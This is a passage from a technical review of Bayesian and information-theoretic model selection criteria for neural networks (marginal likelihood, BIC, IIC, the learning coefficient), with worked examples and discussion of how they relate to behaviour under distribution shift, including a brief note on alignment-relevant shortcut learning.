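| Log marginal likelihood minus best fit | −2.31 | −6.91 |
| Variance of the predictive distribution | 1.0099 | 1.0100 |

The ratio in the third row is the Occam factor, and its logarithm is the penalty in the fourth row. The name refers to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. A model whose prior is spread over many settings can produce many different datasets, so it gives each a lower probability.

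Widening the prior here divides the marginal likelihood by about 100 (a drop of 4.6 nats in its log) but hardly changes the predictions for new observations. If the true mean is 0, the expected loss on a new observation changes by less than a millionth of a nat, and $n$ times WAIC changes by only about 0.01. Most of the 4.6 nats come from the first prediction, which has a variance of 10,001 under the wide prior and 2 under the narrow one. If the first observation is close to 0, its log predictive density is 4.3 nats lower under the wide prior. By the eleventh observation, the two predictive variances are 1.10 and 1.09.

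This can change which model ranks first. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 observations around a straight line and compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic. They varied the prior variance of every coefficient except the intercept.

| Prior variance | Constant | Straight line (true) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.8 | −155.6 | −156.1 |
| 1 | −158.8 | −156.3 | −157.8 |
| 10,000 | −158.8 | −160.8 | −166.9 |

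The entries are log marginal likelihoods, so higher is better. With the vague prior, the constant model scores highest, although it is the wrong model. An analyst who picks a vague prior to stay neutral in effect favors the model with the fewest coefficients.

### The Laplace approximation and BIC

For a neural network, the integral over the prior has no closed form. Estimating it by averaging the likelihood over weights drawn from the prior doesn't work in practice, because almost no random draw fits the data.

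The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak, $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. For a model with $d$ parameters it gives

$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D\mid\theta_{\text{MAP}}) + \log\pi(\theta_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac d2\log 2\pi - \tfrac12\log\det A,$$

where $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log[p(D\mid\theta)\pi(\theta)]$ at the peak. The first term is the fit, and the other three together approximate the log of the Occam factor. The formula is exact in the one-parameter example, because the posterior there is normal.

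The Laplace approximation leaves out everything away from one peak of the posterior. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, illustrate this with a parameter $w$ that affects the data only through $\sin w$. Widening the prior on $w$ adds settings that fit the data well about as fast as settings that fit poorly, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate keeps falling because it includes only one peak. Neural networks also have many separate peaks, so the approximation can penalize a wide prior more than the exact calculation would.

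The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) goes further and keeps only the terms that grow with $n$. In a regular model the curvature in every direction grows in proportion to $n$, so $\log\det A$ is about $d\log n$ plus a constant, and

$$\text{BIC} = \log p(D\mid\hat\theta) - \tfrac d2\log n.$$

Many texts multiply BIC by −2. In the one-parameter example, the penalty is 2.30 nats under either prior because BIC doesn't depend on the prior. This is close to the exact value for the narrow prior but 4.6 nats off for the wide one. Neural networks are singular, so half the parameter count is too large a multiplier for $\log n$.

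### Choosing architectures and symmetries

In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation needed for the Laplace approximation enough to use it on image classifiers. They did this by simplifying the matrix $A$, for instance by keeping only its diagonal. During training, their method adjusts each layer's prior precision (the inverse of the prior variance) to raise the estimated marginal likelihood. After training, it ranks the networks by that estimate.

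They ranked around 40 networks on each of three image datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, the Spearman correlation between marginal likelihood and test accuracy was 0.97. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, it was 0.69, probably because the marginal likelihood was often highest for a much smaller, slightly less accurate network. These are good results for a score that uses no held-out data, but the test images came from the same source as the training images.

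The marginal likelihood can also detect symmetries. Ordinary training does this poorly because a symmetry constrains the model, and constraining a flexible model never improves its best fit to the training data. *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood* (2018) explains why the marginal likelihood differs. Suppose the correct output is the same for an input and its mirror image. After learning from one half of the data, a model with this symmetry built in predicts the mirrored half confidently and correctly, so its later one-step-ahead terms are high. A model without the symmetry may fit the full training set equally well, but it has to learn each half separately. A model with the wrong symmetry makes confident errors on the second half, so its marginal likelihood is low.

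*Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) used this idea to learn invariances in deep networks from the training data of MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Both the marginal likelihood and test performance improved. The approximation remains a weak point. *Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning* (2021) computed the marginal likelihood over only a network's last layer and found that this shortcut could fail on more complex architectures.

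### When the ranking is wrong

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the marginal likelihood is well suited to testing hypotheses fixed in advance, such as general relativity and its rivals, but poorly suited to choosing a trained model. It measures how probable the training data were under the prior, while a developer wants to know how probable new data are under the posterior.

Their clearest example involves no approximation. They generated 100 noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves up to order 9, and fitted one model with waves up to order 9 and another that stopped at order 3. Every coefficient had a prior variance of 1. The order-9 model fitted the true curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the order-3 model. That difference corresponds to odds of more than ten billion to one in favour of the wrong model.

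The one-step-ahead terms explain the result. The order-9 model made better predictions from about 50 points onwards, but it predicted the first points so poorly that its total stayed lower until $n = 297$. The prior caused those poor early predictions. The true high-order coefficients were small, and when Lotfi and colleagues gave the order-9 model a prior that narrowed as the order of the wave increased, it predicted well at both small and large sample sizes.

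This also limits estimates of the marginal likelihood based on how fast a network trains, such as those Lyle (2022) derived from training losses in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*. A model that learns quickly tends to have high one-step-ahead terms, but Lotfi and colleagues constructed one that learned faster than its rival and still had the lower marginal likelihood because its first predictions were so bad.

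They then returned to architecture choice and trained 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, following the set-up of Immer and colleagues. This time they held the prior precision fixed. At a precision of 100, the Laplace estimate correlated positively with test accuracy. As the precision fell to 0.1 and 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed.

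The one-parameter example suggests why. Lowering the prior precision from 100 to 0.001 multiplies the prior variance by 100,000, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by up to 5.8 nats for every weight that the data determine closely. Larger networks have more such weights and tend to be more accurate, so the log marginal likelihood falls most for the most accurate networks.

Tuning the precision restored a positive correlation. This largely reconciles the two papers, since Immer and colleagues had tuned the precision of each layer before ranking the networks. But the amount of tuning mattered, because with a single precision for the whole network, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks and turned positive only when the residual networks were included. Lotfi and colleagues note that there is no general rule for how many prior settings to tune, and without test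 results a developer could not tell which case applied.

Defenders of the marginal likelihood can appeal to PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average loss on new data using the training loss and the distance between posterior and prior. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) argues that a high marginal likelihood guarantees good out-of-sample performance through these bounds, but considers the debate far from settled. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the guarantee applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. Comparing $k$ models adds $\log k$ to the bound's penalty, and tuning a continuous prior setting by gradient ascent removes the guarantee. The bounds also assume that new data come from the training distribution.

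### Conditioning on part of the data

If the early predictions cause the trouble, one remedy is to leave them out. The conditional marginal likelihood keeps only the terms from the $m$-th example onwards:

$$\log p(D_{\ge m}\mid D_{<m}) = \sum_{i=m}^n \log p(y_i\mid x_i, D_{<i}).$$

In the one-parameter example, if the first ten observations also average 0, conditioning on them reduces the penalty for the wider prior from 4.6 nats to 0.04. Fong and Holmes had already proposed a version of the conditional marginal likelihood averaged over all orderings of the data. In their polynomial example, conditioning on a tenth of the observations was enough for the straight line to score highest, even with a prior variance of 10,000.

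Lotfi and colleagues found that the conditional marginal likelihood ranked the order-9 wave model first when they conditioned on 85 of the 100 points. They report scores of 28.9 and 11.45. The first must be a mistake, because predictions for the remaining 15 points can total at most about 21 nats when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. They also give 28.9 as the model's full marginal likelihood. Their plot of the one-step-ahead terms supports the same ranking.

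Across the 25 image networks, the conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy at every prior precision tested. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident, and overconfidence lowers any score built from log probabilities. Recalibrating their probabilities improved the correlation.

The conditional marginal likelihood may not add anything to an ordinary held-out loss. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a critical reply published in ICLR Blogposts in 2024, argues that it is closely related to cross-validation and that cross-validation is usually the better choice for a model that stops learning after release.

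The held-out loss averages each example's probability over the posterior and then multiplies across examples, while the conditional marginal likelihood multiplies first and then averages. Suppose a posterior consists of two equally probable settings of the weights. The first gives the correct labels of two held-out examples probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging first gives 0.5 for each example and a total log probability of 2 log 0.5 = −1.39. Multiplying first gives 0.09 for both settings, so the log conditional marginal likelihood is log 0.09 = −2.41. The held-out loss is the right measure for a classifier with fixed weights, because the conditional marginal likelihood scores a system that updates its posterior after each example.

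The post's author also found an error in the code for the network experiment. The code averaged first, so the first version of the paper plotted the held-out loss but labeled it the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues corrected the error and reported qualitatively similar results. They replied that it affected one panel of one figure, that most of their experiments were exact, and that they had never proposed the score as a replacement for cross-validation.

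ICLR Blogposts compared the mistaken plot with the corrected one and found that the held-out loss of the averaged prediction tracked test accuracy better than the conditional marginal likelihood did. Lotfi and colleagues had reported the opposite, but their held-out loss came from a single setting of the weights. For the convolutional networks, this single-setting loss and the conditional marginal likelihood were nearly identical, which suggests that the Laplace samples contributed little. The comparison is rough because the author judged the plots by eye and some values differed by about half a nat between the two versions of the paper. Still, it gives a developer with a held-out set no reason to compute the more complicated conditional marginal likelihood.

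The post also reports a small regression experiment in which every score failed at some point. It compared three Bayesian linear models with different priors and noise levels, all wrong to some degree, on up to 500 training examples. The full marginal likelihood did not identify the best model. The conditional version, computed on half of the available data given the other half, identified it only after about four fifths of the examples were available.

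### What the prior can say about shifted data

Like WAIC, the marginal likelihood stays the same when the deployment distribution changes. It averages over the whole course of learning, so even without a shift it doesn't estimate loss on a new example.

It could still help a developer choose between models that will behave differently after a shift, if the training data bear on the difference. Suppose an input $x$ is either 1 or −1 and the outcome is normal with variance 1. A symmetric model assumes the same mean outcome at both inputs, and a second model has a separate mean for each. Every mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The developer has 100 training examples, all at $x = 1$, with an average outcome of 3. After release, all inputs are at $x = -1$.

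| | Symmetric model | Separate means |
|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood minus best fit | −6.8 | −6.8 |
| Expected loss after release if the true mean at −1 is 3 | 1.42 | 3.77 |
| Expected loss after release if the true mean at −1 is −3 | 19.1 | 3.77 |

This is pure covariate shift. The two marginal likelihoods are equal because the training data contain nothing about $x = -1$. With half the training examples at each input, the symmetric model's log marginal likelihood would be 6 nats higher than the other model's if the true means were both 3, and about 440 nats lower if they were 3 and −3.

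The marginal likelihood can help only if the training data test the constraint and the constraint still holds after the shift. Rotation meets both conditions, because patches in all orientations are available for training and a pathologist at any hospital would give a tissue patch the same label after rotating it. A change of stain is harder. If all the training slides have similar colours, they offer little evidence on whether the model should ignore colour.

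Physical laws are a favourable case. In *Noether's Razor*, van der Ouderaa, van der Wilk and de Haan (2024) trained networks to predict the motion of three bodies under gravity. The law governing this motion is the same wherever the system is and however it is turned. One network had no built-in symmetry, another had the correct symmetries built in, and a third learned its symmetries by maximizing a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. This bound is the average fit under an approximate posterior minus a penalty for that posterior's distance from the prior. They tested all three networks on ordinary data and on two shifted sets, one with the bodies moved and one with a wider spread.

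| Network | Negative bound per example (lower is better) | Error, no shift | Error, moved | Error, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | −9.52 | 0.0016 | 0.0035 | 0.0016 |
| Learned symmetry | −12.81 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
| Built-in symmetry | −11.32 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

The network with the worst bound had the largest error on every test set. (Its bound is printed as −9.52, but the two printed components add up to −0.53. It ranks last either way.) Learning the symmetry cut the error by a factor of about 3 on ordinary data and about 9 on the moved data. With only three networks, two of them almost tied, this is weak evidence of how well the bound would rank a larger set of candidates. The authors also chose a problem in which the symmetry was sure to still hold after the shift.

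In *A Bayesian Approach to Invariant Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a network's improved accuracy on transformed digits came more from its prior than from the data. The network was trained on ordinary handwritten digits with a prior that allowed for invariance to rotations and to flips, and the posterior gave the two almost equal probability. It classified transformed digits clearly better than ordinary networks did, and plain digits slightly worse. The training set contained no artificial transformations, so the gain depended on the modeller guessing in advance which kinds of shift would occur.

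Lotfi and colleagues tested the conditional version under shift as a training objective. They used deep kernel learning, in which a neural network supplies the features for a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model of functions) and the network's weights are tuned using the marginal likelihood. They trained some models on one set of handwritten characters and tested them on another, and trained others to estimate head pose and tested them on the faces of new people. In both cases, tuning with the conditional marginal likelihood gave lower error than tuning with the full one. These results support using it to train models, but they don't show that a model's score predicts its error after a shift.

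A model with a high marginal likelihood can even extrapolate poorly. In another of their examples, they used a small neural network as the mean of a Gaussian process and tuned the network's weights by maximizing the marginal likelihood. The model overfitted and made bad, overconfident predictions outside the range of the training data. The Occam factor did not prevent this, because it does not depend on the mean of a Gaussian process.

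Few experiments compare the marginal likelihood of many trained models with their accuracy after a shift, and recent work has mostly addressed other questions. The 2026 benchmark by Nakai and colleagues concentrates on properties such as sharpness, weight norms and calibration. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) studies whether averaging over an approximate posterior makes sleep-stage classifiers more reliable. It describes the general question as unsettled and cites earlier work in which a more accurate posterior did not necessarily make a network more robust to covariate shift. A convincing test would have to fix the priors before looking at any results on shifted data, because the choice of prior precision alone reversed the ranking on CIFAR even without a shift.

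## Criteria for models with more parameters than data

The large-sample theory behind AIC, BIC and WAIC assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed while the amount of data grows. Neural networks are often overparameterized, with more parameters than training examples, and can usually fit those examples exactly. Researchers have proposed three kinds of criterion for this case. The first computes WAIC's penalty efficiently, the second approximates the marginal likelihood of a model that fits its training data exactly, and the third replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient. All three use only the training data. Researchers have also used the learning coefficient to argue about which solution training will find, and therefore about OOD behaviour.

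### Why counting parameters fails

AIC adds $d/n$ to the training loss. In a linear regression with a known noise level, the training loss falls as the model gains parameters, until there are as many parameters as examples. From that point on, the model fits every example exactly, so the loss cannot fall further. The penalty keeps growing, so among these models AIC ranks the smallest first.

Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, fitted linear regressions to samples of 1,000 handwritten digits, using a varying number of random features (sines and cosines of random combinations of the pixels). Error peaked when the number of features was close to the number of examples, then fell again as it grew further. This pattern is called double descent.

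BIC fails in a different way if the noise level also has to be estimated. For linear regression, on a per-example scale where lower is better,

$$\text{BIC} = 2\log\lVert r\rVert + \left(\frac dn - 1\right)\log n,$$

where $r$ is the vector of training errors. With an exact fit, $r$ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Every perfectly fitting model then gets the same infinitely good score, whatever its penalty.

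A penalty based on the number of parameters also counts parameters that cannot cause overfitting. In a linear model with 1,200 features and 800 examples, at least 400 directions in parameter space have no effect on any training prediction. Noise in the training labels cannot move the fitted weights along those directions, so the penalty should exclude them.

### The Langevin functional variance

WAIC's penalty is the functional variance rather than a parameter count, and directions in parameter space that don't affect the model's predictions on the training data add nothing to it. However, Watanabe's theorem covers only models of fixed size. *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance* (Okuno and Yano, 2021) extends the result to linear regression with more parameters than examples.

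They give the weights a normal prior, which amounts to adding a penalty $\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ to the squared error. Let $a_i$ be the average squared size of the training inputs along their $i$-th principal direction. The total generalization gap, for weights drawn from the posterior, is then

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{a_i}{a_i+\alpha}.$$

Each direction counts as between zero and one parameter. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a direction with $a_i = 1$ counts as 0.91 of a parameter, and a direction with $a_i = 0.001$ counts as 0.01.

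Okuno and Yano proved that the expected functional variance approaches $\Delta$ as the number of examples grows, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ regardless of the number of parameters. The proof requires normally distributed inputs whose total variance stays bounded, and true coefficients that get smaller as their number grows, but the noise need not be normal. A more general version relaxes the requirement on the inputs.

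They tested this on simulated data with 800 examples and 1,200 parameters. The sizes $a_i$ fell quickly in one setting, as $1/i^2$, and slowly in another, as $1/i$.

| Total gap | Fast decay | Slow decay |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 4.5 | 43.5 |
| Functional variance | 4.4 | 40.3 |
| Langevin approximation | 4.3 | 39.4 |
| TIC without the smallest eigenvalues | 277.7 | 721.0 |
| Parameter count | 1,200 | 1,200 |

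The theorem does not cover the slow case, because the total variance of the inputs keeps growing there, but the estimates were still less than 10% too low. TIC was far off in both settings because it roughly counts the directions in which the inputs vary at all.

Computing the functional variance exactly requires the posterior's covariance matrix, which has as many rows as the model has parameters. The Langevin approximation avoids this matrix:

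1. It starts from the trained weights $\gamma_1$.
2. At each step it moves the weights down the gradient of the regularized training loss $\ell_\alpha$ and adds normal noise $e_t$:

$$\gamma_{t+1} = \gamma_t - \frac{\delta n}{4\sigma^2}\nabla\ell_\alpha(\gamma_t) + \sqrt\delta\,e_t.$$

3. It records the log likelihood of every training example at each step.
4. It takes the variance of each example's values across the steps and adds up the variances.

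Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\delta$ is a small step size. The noise keeps the weights moving around the minimum, and for small enough steps their distribution is close to the posterior. Each step is ordinary gradient descent plus noise, so the method needs no second derivatives. On a linear problem with 100 examples and 2,000 parameters, the method took 5.3 seconds, compared with 18.9 seconds for the exact posterior.

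The same procedure can be applied to neural networks, although the proof doesn't cover them. Okuno and Yano tested it on simulated data, using networks with one hidden layer and up to 2,550 parameters. With 50 training examples, the estimate was only 31–65% of the true gap. With 1,000 examples, it was within about 20% of the true gap for the five networks that had more parameters than examples.

They also fitted a network to each of seven small real datasets, with 208 to 949 examples. Across the datasets, training loss plus the Langevin penalty had a rank correlation of 0.75 with 10-fold cross-validation, compared with −0.75 for training loss alone. This test is weak because it ranks datasets by difficulty, whereas a developer needs to rank models on one dataset. Each cross-validation run also started from weights already trained on the full dataset, so the held-out examples had influenced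 the result.

Okuno and Yano define the generalization gap by drawing new outcomes at the same training inputs, so their theorem does not cover new inputs or distribution shift. A pixel that is black in every training image adds nothing to the penalty, however much it varies after release.

### The interpolating information criterion

The interpolating information criterion (IIC) approximates the marginal likelihood. The usual Laplace approximation fails for a model that fits its training data exactly, because the likelihood is highest across a continuous surface of parameter settings rather than at a single point. Hodgkinson and colleagues avoid this problem by switching to a smaller model.

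Let $F(\theta)$ be the list of the model's predictions on the training inputs. With $n$ examples and $m$ outputs each, it contains $N = mn$ numbers. The likelihood of the training labels depends on the weights only through this list. One can therefore group all the weight settings that give the same predictions $z$ and add up their prior probability, which produces a prior $\pi^*(z)$ over predictions. The result is a second model with only $N$ parameters, the predictions themselves, and the same marginal likelihood:

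$$\int p(y\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta = \int p^*(y\mid z)\,\pi^*(z)\,dz.$$

Hodgkinson and colleagues call this Bayesian duality. In the limit of an exact fit, the marginal likelihood is $\pi^*(y)$, the density of the training labels under the prior over predictions.

For linear regression with a normal prior, $\pi^*$ is a normal distribution whose covariance is proportional to $XX^\top$, the matrix of inner products between the feature vectors of the training examples. The criterion is

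$$\text{IIC} = 2\log\lVert\hat\theta\rVert + \frac1n\log\det(XX^\top) - \log n,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the smallest set of weights that fits the data exactly. Lower is better.

For example, two models, A and B, each have three features and are trained on two examples. Both models give each example a feature vector of length 1. The two vectors are similar in model A, with an inner product of 0.8, and unrelated in model B, with an inner product of 0. Both models can fit any pair of labels exactly.

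| IIC | Model A (similar features) | Model B (unrelated features) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels 1 and 1 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Labels 1 and −1 | 1.10 | 0 |

Model A needs only small weights and gets the better score if the two similar inputs have the same label, but if their labels differ, it needs large weights to separate them and its score is worse. The criterion therefore favors features that make the training labels probable. Multiplying every feature by the same constant does not change the score, because the changes in the first two terms cancel.

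For a general model, with $R = -\log\pi$ and $J$ for the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the training predictions, the formula is

$$\text{IIC} = \log\big[R(\hat\theta) - R(\theta_0)\big] + \frac1N\log\det J + \frac1N\log K - \log N.$$

- The first term measures how much less probable the fitted weights are under the prior than the prior's peak, $\theta_0$. It replaces the training loss, which is zero for every candidate.
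- The second term measures sharpness. It is large if small changes to the weights change the training predictions a lot.
- In the third term, $K$ compares the curvature of the prior along the surface of perfectly fitting weights with its curvature at the peak. For linear regression with a normal prior, $K = 1$ and the term disappears.
- The last term corrects for the amount of data.

Hodgkinson and colleagues set the width of the prior to the value that maximizes the approximate marginal likelihood, so the formula has no term for the width. This removes the arbitrary choice of prior precision that reversed the rankings in Lotfi and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, although the shape of the prior still matters.

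The criterion is difficult to use on a large network. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 10 outputs, $J$ would have 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries. The derivation also assumes a loss such as squared error, for which fitting the data exactly means solving a set of equations. It does not cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, so Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest using the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) instead.

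$R$ is the hardest part to supply. In a trained network, the optimizer, its settings and the initial weights all help determine which perfectly fitting solution training reaches, and $R$ has to represent their combined effect. *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues, 2023) leaves the form of $R$ for neural networks to future research.

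The same paper proves that, with high probability and in the limit of an exact fit and many examples, the posterior's average squared error on new data is at most $\tfrac m2\,\text{IIC}$ plus a constant and a noise term. The noise term depends on the prior's peak and not on the trained weights, so among candidates with the same peak, a lower IIC gives a smaller upper bound on the error. The proof assumes that the training and new examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

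Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, derived the criterion for linear models that minimize other measures of weight size, the $\ell^p$ norms. The criterion balances a term for the size of the weights needed for an exact fit against a sharpness term. With $p = 2$, where the norm is ordinary length, the weight term fell and the sharpness term rose as the number of features grew. With $p = 1$, which favours solutions with many zero weights, both terms fell. For $p$ above 2, the formula holds only up to a certain model size, which for $p = 3$ is three times as many features as examples.

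The formulas were tested with random features on eight datasets, seven of images and one of facial and oral temperatures. The Spearman correlation between IIC and test error was 0.79–0.85 on the temperature data and at least 0.94 on the image datasets.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because the candidates for each dataset and norm differed only in their number of features. The weight-size term alone tracked that number almost perfectly, with correlations between −0.97 and −1.00. Wherever test error falls steadily as the model grows, the number of features would rank the candidates just as well. The comparison using polynomial features on the temperature data is more informative because larger models don't keep improving there. In that comparison, IIC stopped falling and tracked the test error. None of these tests involved a distribution shift.

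### The learning coefficient

The last approach keeps the form of BIC but replaces the parameter count. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly the set of good settings shrinks as the standard for "good" rises. Let $\text{vol}(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all settings whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Then

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{\text{vol}(\varepsilon/2)}{\text{vol}(\varepsilon)}.$$

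If the excess loss is $w^2$ for a single weight $w$, the good settings are those with $|w| < \varepsilon^{1/2}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ divides their volume by $2^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the excess loss is $w^4$, the minimum is flatter and $\lambda = 1/4$. A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$, and a singular model of the same size can have a much smaller $\lambda$.

The local learning coefficient applies the same definition to the neighbourhood of one solution. It enters an expansion of the free energy, which is the negative log of the marginal likelihood. For a region around a solution $\theta^*$,

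$$F_n \approx n L_n(\theta^*) + \lambda(\theta^*)\log n,$$

where $L_n$ is the average training loss and the largest omitted term is of order $\log\log n$. With $\lambda = d/2$ this is BIC's approximation. The posterior puts more weight on a region with lower free energy, and the odds between two regions are the exponential of the difference.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the expansion to show that a simpler but less accurate solution can have more posterior weight than a better one. The simpler solution is ahead as long as

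$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\text{difference in }\lambda}{\text{difference in loss}}.$$

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 nats and $\lambda = 5$, and a more accurate one has a loss of 0.48 nats and $\lambda = 15$. The right-hand side is then 10/0.02 = 500, and $n/\log n$ reaches 500 at about $n = 4{,}168$.

| Training examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, accurate | Lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
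| 1,000 | 534.5 | 583.6 | 49.1 (simple) |
| 4,168 | 2,125.7 | 2,125.7 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5,046.1 | 4,938.2 | 107.9 (accurate) |

With 1,000 examples, the odds are about $e^{49}$ to 1 for the simple solution, and with 10,000 they are overwhelmingly against it. The crossover point is approximate because the calculation assumes that the omitted terms cancel.

The accurate solution starts to predict new data better long before the posterior concentrates on it. One more training example raises the free energy by about $L_n(\theta^*) + \lambda/n$, which is the expected loss on that example. At $n = 500$, this loss is 0.51 for both solutions. Between 500 and 4,168 examples, the posterior therefore concentrates on the solution that predicts new data worse. Lotfi and colleagues found this problem with the marginal likelihood, which also includes the early predictions in its total.

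If two solutions have equal training loss, the comparison between them depends only on their coefficients $\lambda$. With 1,000 examples, a simpler solution with $\lambda = 5$ scores 69 nats better than one with $\lambda = 15$, and the difference grows with more data.

### Estimating the local coefficient

For a trained network, nobody can compute the volumes in the definition directly. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use an estimator that Lau and colleagues derived from WBIC:

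$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(\theta)] - L_n(\hat\theta)\big).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the vector of trained weights, and the average is over weights drawn from a distribution proportional to $\exp\{-n\beta L_n(\theta) - \tfrac\gamma2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\}$. The factor $\beta$, often $1/\log n$, flattens the posterior, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the samples closer to $\hat\theta$. The sampler takes noisy gradient steps, much like the Langevin method above, but usually on small batches of data. The coefficient is low if the loss rises only a little as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$.

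The one-parameter normal model gives a quick check. Its loss rises by half the squared distance from the minimum, and without the pull the samples have variance $1/(n\beta)$. The average rise is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2, as it should be. With the pull, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta}{n\beta+\gamma}.$$

For $n = 100$ and $\beta = 1/\log n$, this is 0.48 if $\gamma = 1$ and 0.09 if $\gamma = 100$. A developer comparing two networks would have to use the same settings for both, and the pull could still affect one estimate more than the other.

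Wang and Murfet estimated the coefficient for transformers with three layers and four attention heads. They also sampled parameter values near those of a language model with 3 million parameters to measure how its components respond to changes in the training data. These models are all much smaller than commercial ones.

### A guarantee beyond Bayesian inference

Most theorems about the learning coefficient concern the Bayesian posterior, while developers train networks by minimizing a loss. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved a bound that does not depend on the training method. Let $\theta_0$ be a setting that minimizes the expected loss over all possible settings. For any weights $\theta$ within a small distance $r$ of $\theta_0$,

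$$L_P(\theta) \le L_n(\theta) + 96\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda(\theta_0)\,A B}{n}} + C r^2 + \eta$$

with probability at least $1 - \exp(-n\eta^2/2B^2)$. $B$ is the largest possible loss near $\theta_0$, $A$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $C$ is another constant.

The proof first shows that the expected loss curves upward in at most $2\lambda$ directions at a minimum. The number of these directions then limits how many substantially different functions exist near $\theta_0$, and fewer functions leave less room to overfit. The parameter count does not appear explicitly.

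The bound is far too loose to use as a forecast. With $\lambda = 50$, $A = B = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the square-root term alone is 9.6, although no loss can exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 92 million examples, and the term $Cr^2$ does not shrink with more data.

The assumptions are also hard to check. The model must be able to reach the lowest loss any function can achieve, and the trained weights must lie close to a minimum of the expected loss, which the developer cannot observe. The loss must also be an analytic function of the weights, which rules out ReLU networks. In Muta and Imaizumi's experiments on small networks, the link between curvature and the estimated coefficient held roughly for the smooth GELU activation, but the ReLU results did not clearly support it. The theorem therefore gives mainly a qualitative reason to expect that, near the best settings,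 a low coefficient goes with a small generalization gap on data from the training distribution.

### From simplicity to behaviour under shift

None of the quantities so far contains any information about the deployment distribution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues nevertheless connect the learning coefficient to OOD behaviour, through an argument about which solution a network learns:

1. Training data usually leave the solution underspecified. Many settings of the weights have almost the same low loss.
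2. Some of these settings compute their answers in different ways, so they agree on the training distribution and disagree elsewhere.
3. The posterior chooses between them by trading loss against the learning coefficient.
4. Ordinary training behaves roughly like the posterior, with further training steps acting like additional data.
5. The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity therefore helps to decide how the trained model behaves after a shift.

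They are concerned with AI alignment, the problem of getting a system to try to do what people want. The intended behaviour may involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut that matches it on most training inputs may be much simpler. A model trained on finite data could learn the shortcut even if the training data single out the intended behaviour as the best solution. They add that pruning or quantizing a model before release could make this worse, because both reduce complexity but lose some accuracy.

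Step 4 is the least secure, because the theorems cover the posterior, and Wang and Murfet call the correspondence with ordinary training a hypothesis. Carroll and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for it. They trained transformers on in-context linear regression, in which the network has to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, training first approached a solution that generalizes, with a lower estimated coefficient, and later converged to one that memorizes, with a higher estimated coefficient. This order matches the crossover in the worked example, with training steps in place of $n$.

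Wang and Murfet went further and tried to change which solution training finds. They trained small transformers to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training set left out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is badly nested, such as "))((". A rule that checks the nesting and a rule that only checks that the counts are equal therefore both fit the training data perfectly. The OOD test uses the omitted sequences, on which the nesting rule scores near 100% and the counting rule near 0%.

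For each training sequence, they estimated how much giving it more weight would raise the coefficient of each solution. They then added two kinds of synthetic sequences to the training data. The two rules agree on how to classify every added sequence, so the new data do not directly favour either rule. They trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Change in the coefficients | Mean OOD accuracy |
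|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" sequences | Higher for the nesting rule, almost unchanged for the counting rule | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" sequences | Lower for both, most of all for the nesting rule | 49.7% |

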